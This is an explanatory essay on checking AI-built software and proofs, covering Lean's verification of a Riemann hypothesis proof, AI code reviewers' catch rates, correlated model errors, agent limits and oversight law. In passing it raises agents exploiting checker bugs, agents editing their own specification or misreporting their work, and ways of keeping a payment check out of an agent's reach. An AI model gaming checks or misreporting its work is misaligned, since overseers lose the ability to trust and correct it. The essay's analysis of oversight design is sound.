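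*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes the same problem in AI code review. Without an outside specification, the reviewing model has only the code, so it can check whether the code is consistent but not whether it does what people wanted. Bun's test suite was more useful because it existed before the translation it tested. The wholesaler could get some of that independence by having a clerk write down the expected results from the contracts before the agent starts.

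A company can also check its tests through mutation testing, which means damaging the code on purpose and counting how often a test fails. Oertel and colleagues used the same kinds of damage in their experiment on people, changing numbers by one, reversing conditions and swapping plus for minus in programs that included an invoice calculator. If the wholesaler plants 100 such errors and the tests catch 70, a real error of the same kind could easily go undetected. But a high score shows only that the tests detect changes in the code's present behaviour, which may itself be wrong. The test for the Irish due date would catch any change to the 30 days but still require the wrong starting date.

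### A proof of 17 million lines

A formal proof can cover every case that a statement describes, including cases nobody thought to test. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers do the checking because there are too many steps for people. In Lean, the system most popular with mathematicians, each step has to follow from a definition, an axiom or an earlier result. For example, to prove that the square of an even number is even, one writes the number as 2k and its square as 2 × 2k². A small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if one fails. It applies the same checks whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

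On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean. A person reading 300 lines an hour would need about 57,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work. The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that it was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes through four questions:

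1. Is the statement right? It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. Does the code prove that particular statement? Two separate tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found that they matched exactly.
4. Is the proof valid? Lean's kernel and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

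Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one of those checkers, nanoda, finished checking the whole export in under 28 minutes. Rubinstein (2026) ran his own checks at the University of Waterloo and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the result depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added an extra assumption. Both used Claude Code to run their checks, but Rubinstein published his scripts so that anyone can repeat his.

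Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, and the new version passed the same kinds of check. It would take about 250 hours to read at 300 lines an hour, though Lean proofs probably take longer to read than ordinary code. The team also published a "readable edition", which is about four times as long. Agents can evidently shrink a very large proof when asked, but the shortest version isn't necessarily the easiest to follow.

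Mathematicians knew within a day that the Riemann hypothesis was true, but they were still working out why. Rubinstein is writing a guide to the argument with the help of three AI systems. The draft of 22 November ran to 265 pages and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. Knowing that the theorem is true is enough for anyone who wants to use it, but would not be enough for an auditor, who often has to find out why a rule exists.

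### The wrong statement and the faulty checker

A valid proof is little use if it proves the wrong thing. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the Lean statement is false. Anyone who tried to prove it would discover the error. A statement that is true but weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof.

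Lean code commonly proves a weaker statement than the paper it accompanies. OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper settles a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

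Checking a theorem's statement can itself take a lot of reading. An AI-assisted project by the company Axiom Math proved the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the building blocks of symmetry. The definitions needed to understand the statement take up about 5,600 lines, and Xena knew of no one who had carefully checked them all. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was much easier to check because people had already checked its definitions for other purposes.

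The checker can also be wrong. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it because a missing check made it possible to prove a falsehood, from which any statement can be proved. Nanoda also accepted it. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), the proof happened to exploit an unrelated bug in an old version of nanoda, and nanoda's developers had fixed that bug the week before. Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of receiving a short demonstration of the kernel bug.

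In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival system Isabelle, concluded that second checkers were hardly worth the trouble. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the first had missed. That is a serious objection to relying on several checkers, but the Collatz case only partly supports it, since an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof. The Riemann proof doesn't settle the matter, because there was no error for any checker to catch.

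Lean's developers have since added checkers that come with proofs of their own. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes one called con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under close supervision. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. The proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so some circularity remains. Bugs in the software that runs con-leche could also cause it to give wrong results, so there is a second version in another programming language. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that some people feared agents would exploit bugs in Lean instead of doing the proofs, but he had not yet seen one do this without being asked.

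### What could be proved about refunds

Formal proofs now take far less work to produce. Hales's formal proof about the densest way to stack spheres took about 20 work-years. In 2026, agents at Anthropic produced 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Computing power is still a constraint, and the Xena post describes having to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores to compile that proof.

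For some ordinary software, correct behavior can be stated clearly enough to prove that the software meets it. For a compiler, that statement comes from the definition of the programming language. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested C compilers and found errors in the unproved parts of one, CompCert, but none in the parts with a formal proof.

Most of what the wholesaler's software does has no specification as precise as the definition of a programming language. Suppose the wholesaler asks the agent to prove that the software never pays a refund above €2,000 unless a manager has approved it. The agent supplies a proof, and every checker accepts it. The hotel can still receive its €2,400 without approval in three payments of €800, because the rule covers only single refunds. The wholesaler could instead limit the total for one claim, but then someone must define what counts as one claim. Even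 a perfect rule about approvals would guarantee only that the log contains an approval, not that the manager read the letter.

Proof is therefore most useful for a few important rules that people can state completely. The wholesaler could prove that every invoice total equals the sum of its lines plus tax, and that no agent can give itself access to the bank account. It could not prove that the discounts match the sales director's promises unless someone had first recorded them all.

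### How many defects AI reviewers catch

An AI reviewer receives a proposed change, usually with the rest of the repository and the author's description, and lists suspected faults. Unlike people, it can look at every change. The share of faults it catches varies widely between studies.

The highest figure comes from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, which used 1,000 past changes to open-source projects, each containing a bug that people had since confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the change merged, and people found the other half afterwards. Claude Opus 5 named the bug in its first five comments in 71.9 percent of cases, compared with 47.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 a few months earlier. A review cost about $3 and took ten minutes.

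The study also reports that people and Claude together would catch 82.1 percent of the bugs, but that number depends largely on how the researchers assembled them. People had caught one half by definition, and Claude caught 64.2 percent of the other half. A real team could do much better or worse.

Other tests gave lower figures. In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), the strongest systems found about a third of known defects, and a commercial product, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1 percent. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), AI reviewers found about 40 percent of the issues that human reviewers had raised. The studies used different models, bugs and scoring rules, so their percentages can't be compared directly.

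The wholesaler should expect results below the best figure. On two large private repositories, the same agents' performance fell by up to 25.5 percent. Only 23 percent of the bugs in those repositories were visible in the changed lines alone, compared with 46 percent in the open-source projects. Finding the rest required knowing about other files or the business, or running the program. The agents rarely ran anything and spent most of their steps searching and reading.

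The AI reviewers opened the file with the bug in 95.6 percent of the reviews but identified the bug in only 56.2 percent. Some took the author's word for what the code did. In a change to Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment and the description both stated what the code was supposed to do. If the wholesaler's agent describes a change as "tidying, no effect on discounts", an AI reviewer may take that as evidence that discounts are unaffected.

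False alarms are another problem. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test in which twelve models judged hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5 percent of the faulty designs, but they also rejected between 2 and 59 percent of the correct ones. If 50 of the wholesaler's next 1,000 changes are faulty, a reviewer that misses 3.5 percent of them catches 48. People then have 19 false alarms to look into if it rejects 2 percent of the correct changes, and about 560 if it rejects 59 percent.

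Even a reviewer that caught every bug would do only part of what human review does. Osmani (2026), in *The Code Nobody Reads*, cites a 2013 study at Microsoft in which only 14 percent of 570 review comments were about defects. Much of the rest passed on knowledge or suggested better approaches. In the open-source comparison, human reviewers were better than agents at noticing hard-to-maintain code, although agents were better at finding severe bugs.

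### Whether a second model helps

A second reviewer adds most if it misses different faults from the first. Suppose each misses a share p of all faults, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. The share that both miss is then

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two reviewers each miss 30 percent of problems and their misses are unrelated, only 9 percent of problems get past both. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, 19.5 percent do, and with a correlation of 1, 30 percent do, so the second reviewer adds nothing. Two copies of one model have the same training, so they may tend to miss the same problems.

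In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs and documents that Claude had written. Two separate reviews by Claude together found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by a different model together found 56.7 percent. Of the errors found by at least one of the two Claude reviews, 52 percent were found by both, compared with 41 percent for Claude and the other model.

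This result is weaker evidence for mixing models than it appears, because two reviews by GPT-5.4 alone were not significantly worse than the mixed pair. GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. The study is also small, and Song excluded one set of Claude's reviews because it was unclear whether they were unedited model output.

Other results are less encouraging. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), all five models found nothing in 19 of 150 samples, and adding a second model's comments mostly added false alarms. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7's reviews of GPT-5.5's programs led to 26 repairs of failing programs but broke 5 that had worked. With the roles reversed, the reviews led to 3 repairs and broke 13 working programs. A weaker reviewer can therefore do harm if the model that wrote the code has to act on its comments.

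Better models might not solve this. Song cites research on more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models made more similar errors. The questions were mostly multiple-choice, so the result may not carry over to code. If it does, second opinions from AI will catch a smaller share of the remaining mistakes as models improve.

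### Testing an AI's explanation

The auditor could also ask an agent to explain the code. The little evidence on whether this improves understanding is mixed. Oertel and colleagues cite a study in which GitHub Copilot helped 15 people do tasks in an existing codebase without improving their comprehension of it, though those who often checked Copilot's output understood more. In another study, with 21 participants, comprehension was much the same with and without AI. In a third, a graph of an agent-built project helped 16 developers see how its components were related. The few participants in Shen and Tamkin's study who asked for explanations along with code did well on the quiz, but they may have been more eager to learn.

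An explanation can also be clear and wrong. Suppose the agent tells the auditor that the hotel chain gets 7 percent off because it orders so much. She can test this without reading the code by rerunning last month's invoices with half the orders. If the discount stays at 7 percent, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. If it shrinks, she knows how the software behaves but still needs to check the contract to see whether anyone agreed to the discount.

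### Limits on the agent

A company can make all of these checks easier by limiting what the agent may do. Osmani, who helps to build a coding tool, argues that the case for not reading code depends on how hard it is to check unread work and to undo a failure the checks miss, and the wholesaler can make both easier.

Small changes are easier to check. In the study of 1,000 open-source changes, the odds that an AI reviewer found the bug fell by about 41 percent with each standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of the change's size. For example, a 72 percent chance of finding the bug would fall to 60 percent. Bugs were also harder to find in changes that mixed several kinds of files. These findings are correlations. Splitting work into small pieces also gives people more pull requests to approve, so a limit on the size of each change works best with a cap on the total.

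Small changes are also easier to reverse, but restoring old code does not take back an email or a refund that has already been sent. The wholesaler could hold payments for a day before they leave the bank, and run a new version beside the old one for a month to compare the invoices they produce. Both take some time and money, but they give people a chance to object before the damage is done.

Whoever asks for a change could explain the reason in one or two sentences before the agent starts, in a record the agent can't edit. At two minutes each, 200 changes a month would take under seven hours. An agent could write the reasons to save this time, but then the auditor would again be checking the agent's own account of its work.

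The specification needs a human owner for a similar reason. An agent may propose changes to it, but if the agent can also accept them, it can change the specification to match its own mistakes. Giving the specification to AI reviewers may not help much, since Song found no clear gain from showing them the original requirements, and the two weaker models did slightly better without those requirements. The wholesaler may get more from turning a specification into test cases than from giving it to a reviewer.

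Some parts of a system can stay simple enough for people to read. In Lean, for example, a small kernel can guard 17 million lines because nothing counts as proved until the kernel accepts it. The wholesaler could put a 300-line program between its software and the bank. Before each payment, this program would add up all recent refunds to the customer. If the total exceeded €2,000, it would ask for the manager's own key and tie her approval to the exact amount. An auditor could read the program in an hour. The agent could rewrite everything else without getting around this check, as long as the agent had no other route to the bank and no permission to change the program. The program would not catch a false reason in a refund letter, but it would have stopped the three payments of €800.

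Drills show whether the company could manage without the agent. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* recommends that people who supervise AI regularly practise working without it, as pilots practise flying without autopilot, though it offers no evidence of how well this works in offices. The wholesaler's quarterly day of billing by hand would provide this practice. Restoring last month's version on a spare machine is a separate test, because the backup could be broken even if the clerks can bill by hand.

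The company could also have people and a different agent rebuild one module from its specification alone, then compare the old and new versions on past invoices. Each difference would point to a rule nobody had written down, such as the hospitals' ten extra days. Bun's translation cost about 31 cents per original line in model usage. At that rate, rebuilding the 600-line reminder module would cost less than $200, though the clerks' time spent investigating the differences would cost more. Bun's agents could see the old code, but here that would let them copy the unwritten rules the comparison is meant to find.

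### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that a person can understand their abilities and limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. The person must also stay alert to automation bias. Article 12 requires the systems to record events automatically. Organisations that use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months, so the logs may be gone by the time an auditor examines a decision from two years ago.

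These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). An agent that maintains invoicing software would probably not count as high-risk.

The EU's data protection law already restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect individuals. According to the World Economic Forum, regulators do not accept a token human review. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the machine and know enough to weigh the relevant data. This comes close to requiring comprehension, but it concerns single decisions about people, so it would not cover the hotel's refund or the software behind it.

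American rules mostly concern developers of the most advanced models. Six of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The commitment is voluntary. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028 and is the first state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

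None of these laws and commitments requires anyone to test whether people still understand what agents have built. The AI Act comes nearest, because it requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An inspector might accept a training certificate as proof, but she would learn more by asking the overseer to predict what the system will do with an unfamiliar case, then running the system to check the answer.
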